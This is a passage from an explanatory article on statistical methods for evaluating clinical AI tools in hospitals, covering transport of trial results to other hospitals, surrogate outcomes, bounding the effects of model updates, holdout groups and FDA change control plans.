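Regulators draw a similar distinction between borrowing and adjustment. The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian statistics in medical device trials allows sponsors to borrow from earlier studies if they can show that the studies are comparable and discuss the plan with the agency in advance. This guidance is relevant to hospital algorithms because many are legally medical devices. In January 2026, the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. The draft would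 allow borrowing from external data in a trial's main analysis, but the agency expects sponsors to justify the relevance of the data, specify the prior in advance and examine what happens if the data conflict with the trial.

Adjusting for baseline characteristics needs much less justification. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the subject encourages it in randomised drug trials, as long as sponsors specify the method beforehand. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on using a procedure called PROCOVA in trials with continuous outcomes. PROCOVA adjusts for a prognostic score from a model trained on historical data.

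A hospital testing a tool for its own use does not normally need a regulator to approve its statistical analysis. It would still be wise to write down, before the trial ends, how much bias it is willing to assume in its records, because nobody can choose that amount impartially after seeing that one value gives a significant benefit and another does not.

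## Extending a trial to other patients and longer follow-up

Pooling is worthwhile only if confounding in the routine comparison is small. Even when it is larger, analysts can use routine data to see how another hospital's patients differ from those in a trial, and how short-term outcomes relate to outcomes after the trial ends.

### Transporting a trial to other patients

Transport means estimating the effect a tool would have in a target population, such as the inpatients of a hospital that took no part in the trial. Analysts need the characteristics, assignment and outcome of every trial patient, but only the characteristics of the target patients. Chen and colleagues point out that these methods use no treatment or outcome data from routine records, so confounding in those records cannot bias the result.

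Suppose a trial finds that an alert lowers mortality by 3 percentage points in high-risk patients and 0.5 points in low-risk patients. Half the trial's patients are high-risk, so the average effect is 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −1.75 points. In the target hospital, only 20% are high-risk, and the expected effect is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.0 point. In general,

effect in the target = sum over kinds of patient of (share in the target × effect in the trial).

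When patients are compared on many characteristics, few are exactly alike, so analysts need a statistical model. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes three approaches, which the table illustrates with hypothetical figures.

| Risk | Mortality without the alert | Mortality with the alert | Share of trial | Share of target | Weight |
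|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 20% | 17% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| low | 4% | 3.5% | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |

In outcome modelling, analysts use the trial data to fit one model of mortality with the alert and another without it. They apply both models to every target patient and average each model's predictions. Here they would predict 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 6.2% mortality with the alert and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2% without it, a difference of −1.0 percentage point.

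Weighting makes the trial's patients resemble the target's. Analysts pool the two sets of patients, estimate the probability p that a patient with given characteristics is in the trial, and give each trial patient a weight of (1 − p) ÷ p. If the trial has 1,000 patients in each risk group and the target has 2,000 high-risk and 8,000 low-risk patients, p is 1/3 for high-risk patients and 1/9 for low-risk patients. The weights are then 2 and 8, in the same proportion as the 0.4 and 1.6 in the table, and the weighted difference in mortality is again −1.0 point.

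A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For each option, with and without the alert,

mortality in the target = average prediction in the target + weighted average of (observed − predicted) in the trial.

Suppose the outcome model ignores risk and predicts the trial's average mortality for everyone, 10.25% with the alert and 12% without it. In the weighted trial data, observed mortality is 4.05 percentage points below the prediction with the alert and 4.8 points below it without. Subtracting these differences gives the correct rates, 6.2% and 7.2%. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero in each risk group, so the correction changes nothing. The estimate is therefore wrong only if both the outcome model and the weights are wrong.

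Weighting alone tends to be imprecise. Dahabreh and colleagues simulated trials of about 200 patients within cohorts of 2,000, where a characteristic that changed the treatment effect also strongly influenced who took part. The variance of the estimated effect was 0.08 with outcome modelling, 0.15 with a doubly robust method and 1.13 with weighting, even after they rescaled the weights for stability. The trial's own average was precise but far from the effect in the target population. All the models here had the correct form, which favours outcome modelling. On real data, the doubly robust method is usually the better choice despite its higher variance.

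Dahabreh and colleagues also applied the methods to a trial of heart surgery within a larger study of eligible patients, of whom 780 agreed to randomisation and 1,319 declined. In the trial, 17.4% of patients assigned to surgery and 20.4% of those assigned to drugs alone died within ten years, a difference of −3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.7 to 2.7). The estimated effect for the patients who declined was −1.3 points with outcome modelling, −1.9 with weighting and −1.4 with the doubly robust methods. The patients who agreed and those who declined had similar recorded characteristics, so most of the uncertainty came from the size of the trial, which the methods do not increase.

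### What transport assumes

Transport assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would benefit equally in the trial and in the target population. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024), a scoping review, describes a version of this assumption as common to the methods it covers. The characteristics need to capture only the differences between the two populations that change the effect. If an unrecorded illness adds one point to every target patient's mortality with or without the alert, the effect is still −1.0 point.

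However, this depends on whether the effect is constant in absolute or relative terms. The alert lowers high-risk patients' mortality from 20% to 17%, an absolute reduction of 3 points and a relative reduction of 15%. If otherwise similar patients in the target hospital have a mortality of 10% without the alert, the same relative reduction would be only 1.5 points. Analysts should report both calculations if the trial does not show which assumption is more accurate.

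Analysts also can't assume that high-risk patients benefit most. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) studied a programme at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. On the morning of discharge, software predicted each patient's risk of readmission or death within 30 days. Patients with a risk of 25% or more received regular telephone calls from a case manager and help with follow-up appointments. An earlier analysis had linked the programme to about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year, but the benefit appeared somewhat smaller for patients at higher risk.

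Marafino and colleagues estimated that choosing patients by expected benefit instead of risk could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions. That figure is uncertain because it comes from routine data collected before and after the programme's launch. Patients with a predicted risk below 25% also normally received usual care, so there is little direct evidence of how the programme would affect them. Still, how benefit varies with risk matters when transporting a trial's result to another hospital. If the two effects in the alert example were reversed, the expected effect in the target hospital would be −2.5 points instead of −1.0.

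The trial and target populations must also overlap in their characteristics. If 80% of target patients are low-risk but only 5% of trial patients are, each low-risk trial patient has a weight of 16. A trial of 1,000 patients would provide about as much information as 78 patients drawn from the target population, if outcomes vary equally in both groups. Analysts can detect poor overlap by plotting the estimated probabilities of trial participation for both populations and looking for very large weights. They should also compare the weighted trial patients with the target patients on every characteristic.

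The probability of participation can be low even when the two populations overlap well. With 1,000 trial patients and a million records, it is about 0.1% for everyone if the populations are identical. Chen and colleagues avoid such low values by estimating the probabilities from the trial and an equally large random sample of the records.

Weighting cannot represent patients whom the trial excluded. If the trial excluded patients receiving palliative care, analysts should normally exclude them from the target population too. Dahabreh and colleagues would make an exception if the reason for exclusion does not change the intervention's effect, for instance if the trial excluded patients only because they lived in another region.

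If the target hospital has not yet introduced the alert, its outcomes provide a further check. In the example, the model predicts 7.2% mortality without the alert. If the hospital's records show 9%, the hospitals differ in some way that recorded risk does not capture. The alert's effect might still be the same, but that assumption becomes less credible.

Analysts can use the same kind of sensitivity analysis here as for hidden confounders. Suppose the alert lowers mortality by 2 percentage points more when an experienced nurse is on duty, and that one was on duty for 90% of shifts in the trial but 40% in the target hospital. Transporting the trial result then overstates the benefit by 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1 point, which is the entire estimated effect. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) proposes specifying this bias as a function, so that it can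 vary between kinds of patient.

### Why a new hospital is harder to predict for than a new patient

Features of the hospital, such as the nurse in the last example, matter more for a tool than for most drugs. A tablet has largely the same chemical action wherever a patient takes it, but the effect of an alert depends partly on staffing, workflow and trust, which can vary even within one network. For example, use of the button-operated AI Consult varied across the Kenyan clinics.

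Suppose staff in the trial acted on 60% of alerts for high-risk patients, and acting on an alert lowered mortality by 5 points, giving the −3 points in the example. If staff in the target hospital act on only 30% of alerts, the effect is −1.5 points, but reweighting by patient characteristics would still predict −3. The target hospital can't learn its response rate from silent running, because nobody sees the alerts. It could measure the rate in a short pilot and then adjust the prediction, if it is reasonable to assume that acting on an alert helps as much there as in the trial.

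The algorithm's score can also mean something different at another hospital. If one hospital charts blood pressure every four hours and another every eight, two equally ill patients may have different scores. Analysts who match patients by score would then compare patients with different risks.

Adding patients from the same hospitals does little to solve these problems. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between hospitals, H the number of hospitals in the trial and v the sampling variance due to the limited number of patients. The variance of the prediction for a new hospital is

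τ² + τ²/H + v.

Adding patients reduces only v. Adding hospitals reduces the second term, but the first remains however large the trial is, because the new hospital may differ from the average. Suppose a trial with very many patients in each hospital finds an average effect of −2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between hospitals.

| Hospitals in the trial | Standard error of the average effect | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital |
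|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 points | −6.6 to +2.6 |
| 10 | 0.47 points | −5.6 to +1.6 |
| 20 | 0.34 points | −5.2 to +1.2 |

With five hospitals, the trial shows that the alert helps on average (95% confidence interval −3.9 to −0.1), but it cannot rule out harm in the next hospital. These intervals assume that hospital effects follow a normal distribution and that the new hospital resembles those in the trial. A single-centre trial, like most of those Han and colleagues reviewed, provides no estimate of τ.

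Patients in the same hospital share its staffing and workflow, so a trial in five hospitals has only five observations of these features. Analysts could in principle adjust for them, but the trial cannot separate the effects of staffing, workflow and trust. If the decision is important, the new hospital should run its own trial and combine the result with the earlier one. If it treats the five-hospital average as a prior with a standard deviation of 1.64 points, the square root of the formula above, and its own trial has a standard error of 1.5 points, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

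### Predicting long-term outcomes with surrogates

A surrogate is a short-term outcome that researchers use in place of a later one. For example, a trial might measure organ failure in hospital because following patients for a year to count deaths would take too long. Analysts then use routine records to learn how the surrogate relates to the later outcome.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The index is the average long-term outcome among patients in the records who had the same short-term outcomes and background characteristics. Analysts calculate it for every trial patient and compare its average between the randomised groups. The records do not need to show who had the tool, so they can predate its launch.

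Suppose 10% of trial patients with a tool and 15% of those without it have organ failure. In the older records, 40% of patients with organ failure and 10% of other patients die within a year. The predicted one-year mortality is

0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 10 = 13.0% with the tool, and

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 10 = 14.5% without it.

With a single surrogate, the estimated effect on mortality is the effect on organ failure (−5 points) multiplied by the difference organ failure makes to mortality (0.30), which gives −1.5 points.

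Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the tool is unrelated to the long-term outcome among patients with the same short-term outcomes and characteristics. Comparability means that short-term outcomes predict the long-term outcome equally well in the trial and the records. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two datasets, because neither contains the tool, the short-term outcomes and the long-term outcome together.

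Surrogacy fails if the tool affects survival in a way that the surrogate doesn't capture. Suppose the alerts also lead to more courses of strong antibiotics, and the resulting resistant infections after discharge add 2 points to one-year mortality. The true effect is then −1.5 + 2 = +0.5 points, so the tool slightly increases deaths even though the index shows a clear benefit.

It also fails if an unrecorded factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Frail patients, for example, have more organ failure and are also more likely to die for other reasons. If preventing organ failure lowers a patient's one-year risk by 20 points, rather than the 30-point gap in the records, the effect through organ failure is −1.0 point rather than −1.5. The records must therefore allow an unconfounded comparison of patients with and without organ failure, though not of patients with and without the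 tool.

The age of the records can also bias the estimate. Five-year outcomes are available only for patients treated at least five years ago. If treatment of organ failure has since improved and the gap in mortality has fallen from 30 to 20 points, an estimate based on the old records will again exaggerate the benefit.

Using several surrogates can reduce these errors by covering more of the routes from treatment to outcome. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with clickbait. Both attract clicks, but clicks on clickbait do not lead to purchases. Similarly, if patients whose doctors promptly order a lactate test have usually done well, an alert that prompts many more tests will score well on the index even if nobody acts on the results. Adding organ function and length of stay to the index would make this mistake less likely.

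Athey and colleagues tested the index on randomised job-training programmes in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the records of three other sites, without information on who had been assigned to training. The estimate based on employment, earnings and benefits over the first six quarters came close to the measured effect over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. The error shrinks because the index leaves out variation in the final outcome that the surrogates do not predict. This is encouraging, but one of the surrogates, early employment, is an earlier measurement of the final outcome.

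Surrogates for clinical tools are often further from the final outcome. AI Consult improved recorded decisions but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes, and in MASAI detected cancers rose much more than interval cancers fell. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term effects across several trials. Until such evidence exists for a given kind of tool, a hospital should treat the index as a forecast.

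### Using confounded records that include the tool

If the records show who had the tool, analysts can allow for effects on the long-term outcome that don't pass through the surrogate. In *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects*, Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) compare the tool's apparent effect on the short-term outcome in the records with its effect in the trial. If the trial also represents the patients in the records, any difference must come from confounding. They use that difference to correct the long-term effect estimated from the records.

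Suppose the hospital in the example now has one-year outcomes for patients treated since the launch. In routine care, staff chose when to use the tool, but in the trial they used it for every patient assigned to it.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure in the trial | 10% | 15% |
| Organ failure in the records | 20% | 10% |
| One-year mortality after organ failure, in the records | 42% | 40% |
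| One-year mortality without organ failure, in the records | 12% | 10% |

Staff used the tool for sicker patients, so organ failure is twice as common among patients in the records who were treated with the tool as it is in the trial. Comparing the records directly gives a one-year mortality of 0.20 × 42 + 0.80 × 12 = 18.0% with the tool and 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 10 = 13.0% without it, so the tool appears to raise mortality by 5 percentage points.

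The correction takes the frequency of organ failure from the trial and the mortality rates from the records:

0.10 × 42 + 0.90 × 12 = 15.0% with the tool, and

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 10 = 14.5% without it.

The estimate is +0.5 points, which matches the true effect in the example. It includes the harm from antibiotics because the mortality rates are calculated separately for patients with and without the tool. Weighting the records gives the same estimate. Users with organ failure count as half a patient each because they are twice as common in the records as in the trial, and other users count as 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125 patients each.

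This correction assumes what Athey and colleagues call latent unconfoundedness. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics and the same short-term outcome under a given option, whether they received that option must be unrelated to the long-term outcome they would have under it. So any hidden reason for using the tool that also affects one-year survival must show up fully in the short-term outcome. *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) contrasts this with surrogacy, which does not need records of the treatment but requires the short-term outcomes to capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome.

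The assumption fails if staff also use the tool more for patients who live alone, and these patients have organ failure no more often than others but die more often after discharge. If this adds 1 point to mortality among patients for whom the tool is used, both with and without organ failure, the true effect is −0.5 points instead of +0.5. *Long-Term Individual Causal Effect Estimation via Identifiable Latent Representation Learning* (2025) gives a non-medical example in which drivers' household expenses may affect how long they stay in the job.

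As with pooling, the difference between the trial and the records might instead arise because the hospitals have different patients or respond differently to the tool. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish these explanations from confounding.

Their main example concerns class size. In Project STAR, a randomised trial, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.157 units after adjustment for pupils' characteristics. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.048 lower in third grade and 0.074 lower in eighth grade, probably because schools put struggling pupils in smaller classes. With the correction, the estimated effect on eighth-grade scores was +0.061.

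In the same data, each extra unit in third-grade scores went with an extra 0.640 units in eighth-grade scores. With third-grade scores alone as the surrogate, multiplying the trial's effect by this slope predicts a gain of about 0.100, which is 0.039 higher than the corrected estimate. Athey and colleagues conclude that class size also affects later scores other than through third-grade scores. But if schools' reasons for choosing small classes affected eighth-grade scores in ways that third-grade scores do not reflect, some of the gap could be due to confounding. In a revised version, *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, Chetty, Athey and Imbens (2025) estimate that reducing class sizes by 25% raises high school graduation rates by 0.7 percentage points.

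### Relaxing the assumption about hidden differences

Frailty and poverty can affect both early recovery and survival years later. In *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022) show that such persistent confounders generally violate both surrogacy and latent unconfoundedness. Their solution uses short-term outcomes from three successive periods, such as a patient's physical function one, two and three months after discharge.

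The method assumes that, for patients alike in frailty and recorded characteristics, function in the first month affects later function and survival only through function in the second month. Any link between the first and third months that remains after adjusting for the second therefore reflects frailty. This allows the first- and third-month measurements to serve as proxies for frailty, and the randomised trial shows how the tool affects them. The method fails if the proxies are only weakly related to frailty, or if a bad first month has lasting effects that the second month's measurement doesn't capture. In tests on a job-training experiment with partly simulated records, the method had smaller errors than methods that ignored persistent confounding.

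*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) handles hidden confounding in records that do not show who was treated, but it needs two additional sets of proxy variables. *Estimating long-term causal effects from short-term experiments and long-term observational data* (2023) allows hidden confounders if all the relationships are linear, but linearity is doubtful for tools that act at a threshold.

A trial can also collect measurements that the records lack. Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, considers records that contain only a coarse version of the characteristic behind the confounding. For example, hospital records might show whether a patient went home, to rehabilitation or to a nursing home, when the characteristic that matters is physical function. In the trial, researchers would record the same destinations and also test function in detail. They could then learn how function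 relates to destination in each randomised group, and use that relationship to infer function from the destinations in the records.

With three destinations, the data can distinguish at most three levels of function, so a more detailed scale would not help. The method also assumes that, among patients with the same function, destination is unrelated to use of the tool and to average long-term survival. That would be false if nursing homes themselves affect survival. In Kawato's job-training example, the corresponding assumption about the long-term outcome did not hold. Without it, the full data gave only a range for the effect, from harm to benefit. Adding the assumption that later earnings do not fall as earlier earnings rise made the whole range positive.

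A new tool has no long-term records of its use, so a hospital cannot at first rely on latent unconfoundedness or the methods that build on it, and would have to start with a surrogate. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) combines this approach with an adaptive trial.

Researchers can also plan to replace the forecast with real outcomes by getting permission to link trial patients to death registers and later hospital records. They can then compare the original randomised groups after one or five years without relying on a surrogate. If the control patients' hospital later adopts the tool, the comparison still measures the effect of having it during the trial period, but not the effect of having it for five years.

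## Predicting the effect of an updated model from an earlier trial

Transport applies a trial's result to other patients but assumes the tool stays the same. A trial tests one model at one threshold, and the vendor may retrain the model or the hospital may change the threshold soon afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, so a new trial for every update is unrealistic.

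Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an existing trial can show about a version of the model that it did not test. For example, an updated sepsis alert will give the same output as the old one for most patients, and the trial has already shown what happens when staff receive that output for those patients. Analysts therefore run the new version on the stored records of the trial's patients and find those for whom staff received the output it would have given.

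### Output and trust

The method rests on a causal diagram, in which each arrow means "influences":

- assignment → model
- model → output and performance
- patient's characteristics → output and outcome
- output → outcome
- performance → outcome

The trial randomises hospitals or other groups of users to a model. The model and the patient's characteristics determine the output, for example an alert or no alert. Performance is a single number, such as accuracy or the share of alerts that are correct, and serves as a proxy for how much staff trust the model. Staff may hurry to a patient when an alert comes from a reliable system but ignore the same alert from a system that is usually wrong.

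Without the arrow from performance to outcome, it would be easy to evaluate every future version. Researchers could run a trial with no alerts in one arm and alerts for every patient in the other, then look up each patient's outcome under whichever output a new model gave. Chen and Oberst reject this design because staff would soon stop responding to a system that always raised an alert, so the trial's results would not apply to a system that raised alerts selectively.

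The diagram has no direct arrow from the model to the outcome, so a new version is assumed to affect patients only through its outputs and performance. An update that also changes the display or comes with new training for users breaks this assumption. For example, AI Consult's switch from a button to automatic signals could change its effect even if its advice stayed the same.

### Three assumptions

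Chen and Oberst add three assumptions to the diagram:

- Better performance does no harm: for a given patient and output, the outcome is at least as good when the output comes from a better-performing model.
- There is a neutral output, such as no alert, after which staff act as they would if the hospital had no model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. Survival, for example, is 0% or 100% for each patient.

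Trial data can refute the assumption about performance if the trial includes two versions that perform differently. Analysts select the patients for whom both versions give the same output and compare outcomes between the arms. If patients do significantly worse with the better-performing version, the assumption is false.

Analysts test the neutral-output assumption by comparing outcomes between two arms among patients who would get no alert in either. One of these can be the control arm. A difference in either direction refutes the assumption. One might arise if staff with the tool took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

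Passing these tests is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. Suppose 1.44% of patients below the alert threshold die in the control arm, and false reassurance raises this to 1.8% in the arm with the tool. A trial would need about 19,000 such patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, before allowing for clustering.

### Deriving the bounds

Analysts sort the trial's patients by whether any version tested in the trial gave the same output that the new version would give. The table shows what analysts can then conclude about survival with the new version.

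| Output of the new version | Arms that gave the same output | Survival with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| no alert | any, including the control arm | equal to survival in those arms |
| alert | a version with equal performance | equal to survival in that arm |
| alert | a version with worse performance | at least as high as in that arm |
| alert | a version with better performance | at most as high as in that arm |
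| alert or no alert | none | between 0% and 100% |

When the trial provides only one limit for a group of patients, the other limit is 0% or 100%. The bounds for the whole population are weighted averages:

lower bound = sum over groups of (share of patients × lower limit),

and the upper bound uses the upper limits in the same way. If several worse-performing versions raised the alert, the one closest in performance to the new version gives the tightest lower limit, although averaging over all of them uses more patients.

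Analysts can estimate the bounds from the trial with inverse-probability weighting, using only patients in the arms that supply each limit.

Chen and Oberst prove that the bounds are as narrow as the assumptions allow. For any trial result that fits the assumptions, the new version's true effect could equal either the lower or the upper bound. A better statistical method therefore cannot narrow the bounds without an additional assumption or a different trial.

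### Raising and lowering a threshold

Suppose a trial compared no alerts with alerts at a score of 65, and found the following mortality.

| Score | Share of patients | Mortality without an alert | Mortality with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60 | 80% | 1% | not observed |
| 60–64 | 10% | 5% | not observed |
| 65–69 | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| 70 or more | 4% | 25% | 20% |

Overall mortality was 2.90% without alerts and 2.58% with them. The hospital wants to raise the threshold to 70. Patients with scores of 65 to 69 would no longer have an alert, and based on the control arm, 10% of them would die. Patients with scores of 70 or more would still have an alert. If analysts measure performance by the share of alerts that are correct, and that share is larger at the new threshold, at most 20% of these patients would die. Overall mortality would therefore be at most 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.70%.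 The lower limit is 1.90%, which would require every patient with an alert to survive. Raising the threshold could therefore increase mortality by at most 0.12 percentage points compared with the trialled version.

Lowering the threshold to 60 is much harder to evaluate, because nobody in the trial with a score of 60 to 64 had an alert. Any fixed threshold creates this lack of overlap. The new alerts cover 10% of patients, whose mortality could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. Performance would also fall, so the trial data no longer provide an upper bound on mortality among patients with higher scores. Overall mortality could therefore be anywhere from 2.08% to 20.8%.

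Chen and Oberst acknowledge such bounds are pessimistic and suggest analysts might assume an alert does no harm apart from its effect on trust. If analysts also assume that the lower threshold does not change trust, the range shrinks to between 2.08% and 2.58%. The new threshold would then be no worse than the old one, but this conclusion comes entirely from the assumptions.

### The four-group simulation

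Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with a simulated trial of alerts for a disease in four equally large groups of patients, here called A to D. An alert helps group A very little, as might happen if clinicians were already watching the patients most likely to fall ill. In the table, m is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and a more accurate model's alerts save slightly more patients.

| Group | Chance of disease | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
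|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 40% + 10m points |
| B | 70% | 40% | 90% + 10m points |
| C | 60% | 30% | 80% + 10m points |
| D | 50% | 20% | 70% + 10m points |

The trial has a control arm and two models. The next table names each model after the groups for which it raises an alert, so model BCD raises one for everybody except group A. The bounds are calculated as if the trial had an unlimited number of patients.

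| Model | In the trial? | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no alerts | yes | – | 30.0% | – |
| B | yes | 42.5% | 43.6% | – |
| CD | yes | 37.5% | 56.9% | – |
| BCD | no | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| AB | no | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

Model BCD is right about the 10% of group A who do not develop the disease, and about 70%, 60% and 50% of groups B, C and D, so its average accuracy is 47.5%. In the trial, 30% of group A survived without an alert, and both bounds on survival use this figure. Models B and CD are less accurate than BCD, so survival in their alerted groups sets the lower limits at 94.25% in group B, 83.75% in C and 73.75% in D. Averaging the four figures gives a lower bound of 70.4%. No model in the trial was more accurate than BCD, so the upper limit for each alerted group is 100%, and the upper bound is (30 + 100 + 100 +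 100) ÷ 4 = 82.5%.

Model AB raises an alert for group A, which no trialled model did, so survival in that group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Survival in group B is between 94.25% and 100%. Groups C and D receive no alert, and their survival rates are 30% and 20%. The bounds on average survival under model AB are therefore (0 + 94.25 + 30 + 20) ÷ 4 = 36.1% and (100 + 100 + 30 + 20) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

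The worst case for model BCD is better than the best case for model AB and every arm of the trial. The trial data are therefore enough to choose BCD. A hospital that chose by accuracy would pick AB instead, and survival would be 23 percentage points lower.

Chen and Oberst ran the simulation with 5,000 patients. If the three arms were the same size and patients were independent, the 95% confidence limits would be about 67% for the lower bound of BCD and 64% for the upper bound of AB, so the choice would still be clear. But if clustering within hospitals made the variances four times as large, the confidence intervals would overlap.

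The example shows that the most accurate model need not be the best, but it isn't a realistic model of a hospital ward. More than two-thirds of its patients develop the disease, and false alarms take no staff time from other patients. Under these assumptions, alerting staff to every patient would be more accurate than any model in the table (67.5%) and would save more patients (76.8%). The simulated trial also could not test whether staff trust alerts more when they come from a more accurate model, because models B and CD never raise an alert for the same patients.

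### What the bounds leave out

The bounds are least informative for rare outcomes. Each percentage point of patients who get an output the trial never tested widens the bounds on mortality by one point. To detect a change of half a point, a hospital needs fewer than 0.5% of patients to get such an output. Clinical knowledge can narrow the bounds. If mortality in the newly alerted group could not plausibly exceed 10%, each point of new alerts widens them by only 0.1 points.

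A single number is also a crude summary of performance. Raising a threshold usually increases the share of alerts that are correct but lowers sensitivity. In the threshold example, judging performance by the share of correct alerts gave a mortality of at most 2.70%. Judging it by sensitivity would make the new version the worse performer and give a mortality between 2.70% and 5.90%. Both results use the same trial data, so analysts need evidence about which aspect of performance their staff respond to. Chen and Oberst suggest a richer measure, such as separate figures for different patient groups, but then one version may be better for some groups and worse for others.

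More trust can also do harm when the output is wrong. Suppose an old model mislabels 10% of scans as normal and radiologists catch half of these errors, so they miss 5%. A new model mislabels only 8%, but radiologists have come to rely on it and catch just a quarter of the errors, so they miss 6%. A patient whose scan is mislabelled is worse off with the more accurate model, which violates the assumption about performance. This seems more serious for tools that reassure clinicians than for alerts that ask them to look again.

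Staff members' trust in a model depends on their experience as well as on the model's performance. A three-month trial may show how staff respond to a new alert, whereas an update two years later may reach staff who have grown tired of alerts. Measured performance does not capture this difference, or any change in patients or staffing since the trial.

The method is also harder to apply to models that score patients repeatedly. It treats each patient as having one set of characteristics and one output, but a deterioration score may change every 15 minutes. An alert in the trial can lead to treatment that alters later readings, so running a new model on those readings does not show what it would have done in an untreated patient. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the versions only up to the first moment when either would have raised an alert. They still have to decide whether alerts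 at noon and three o'clock count as the same output.

### Testing several versions in one trial

Chen and Oberst recommend that trials include several models that differ in which patients they flag and how well they perform. Suppose the hospital in the threshold example had randomised groups of wards to no alerts, an alert threshold of 60 or an alert threshold of 70, and later wanted to use 65. Among patients with scores of 65 to 69, 9% died in the wards with a threshold of 60. Among patients with scores of 70 or more, 21% died in the wards with a threshold of 60 and 19% in those with a threshold of 70.

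If performance again means the share of alerts that are correct, a threshold of 65 would perform better than 60 and worse than 70. Mortality would be between 0% and 9% for patients with scores of 65 to 69, and between 19% and 21% for those with higher scores. Overall mortality would be between 2.06% and 2.68%. The trial could also test the assumption about performance, because two arms raised alerts for the same high-scoring patients. If their mortality had been significantly higher in the arm with the threshold of 70, the assumption would have been wrong.

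The disadvantage is that each arm is smaller. With 30 hospitals, the standard error of a comparison between any two arms is about 22% larger with three arms of ten than with two arms of 15. Dropping the weaker version early, as an adaptive trial might, would expose fewer patients to it but leave less information about future versions that share its outputs. A trial should include only versions that clinicians would consider using, so some future outputs will remain untested.

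### Silent running and a continuing randomised group

Before an update, a hospital can run the new version silently beside the current one to see how often the two disagree and for which patients. If the new version would add alerts for 2% of patients, and 10% of them die under current care, responding to the new alerts could lower overall mortality by at most 0.2 percentage points. The silent run cannot show how much of that reduction staff would achieve.

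Corbin and colleagues note that silent tests can uncover a badly chosen development sample, such as one that excluded patients based on information available only after the prediction. Their system at Stanford stores each prediction with the time it was made and the data used to make it. A trial needs the same kind of archive if analysts are to run later versions of the model on its patients.

A hospital can still measure the effect on outcomes after the trial ends by keeping a small randomised group without alerts, as Corbin and colleagues' system allows. The group provides a current comparison as patients, staff and software change, and its records of untreated patients can be used to retrain the model.

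The harm falls on the patients in that group. Suppose 20,000 patients a year set off an alert at a hospital, and the alert lowers their mortality from 10% to 9%. Hiding it for 5% of them would cause about ten additional deaths a year. After a year, the estimated benefit would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 percentage points either side, which is too wide to confirm a one-point benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the hospital would need to hide the alert for about 7,400 patients, which would take more than seven years and cause about 74 additional deaths. Splitting patients equally would give the same chance in only 16 months but cause about 135 additional deaths.

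A small permanent group is therefore better at detecting a serious failure than at confirming a modest benefit. After one year, the hospital in the example would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.7 points. Seven years of data would give a more precise estimate, but it would be an average over several versions of the model, some of which might no longer be in use.

Once there is good evidence that an alert works, randomising patients between the old and new versions is easier to justify than hiding the alert, provided informed clinicians still disagree about which version is better. The hospital can limit randomisation to patients whose alerts differ between the versions. Suppose the new alerts cover 2% of admissions and lower those patients' mortality from 10% to 8%. Randomising only those patients would require about 3,200 per group, drawn from 320,000 admissions. Comparing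 all admissions, with an overall mortality of 2.5%, would require more than two million per group.

This comparison measures the effect of the changed alerts but not the effect of a change in how much staff trust alerts. The same staff would see alerts from both versions, so their trust would depend on both. If an update might make staff ignore alerts generally, the hospital would need to randomise wards or sites to measure that effect.

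### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask for approval of future updates when it applies to market a device. The FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in final form in August 2025. A change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, but Congress passed a law in 2022 that gives the FDA the power to authorise such plans.

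Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer's plan should specify performance measures and pass marks in advance, keep test data separate from training data, and compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can accumulate. If five updates each lowered sensitivity by 1.9 percentage points, each could pass a 2-point limit against its predecessor, but the total loss would be 9.5 points. A manufacturer must not introduce an update that fails its tests for reasons related to the plan.

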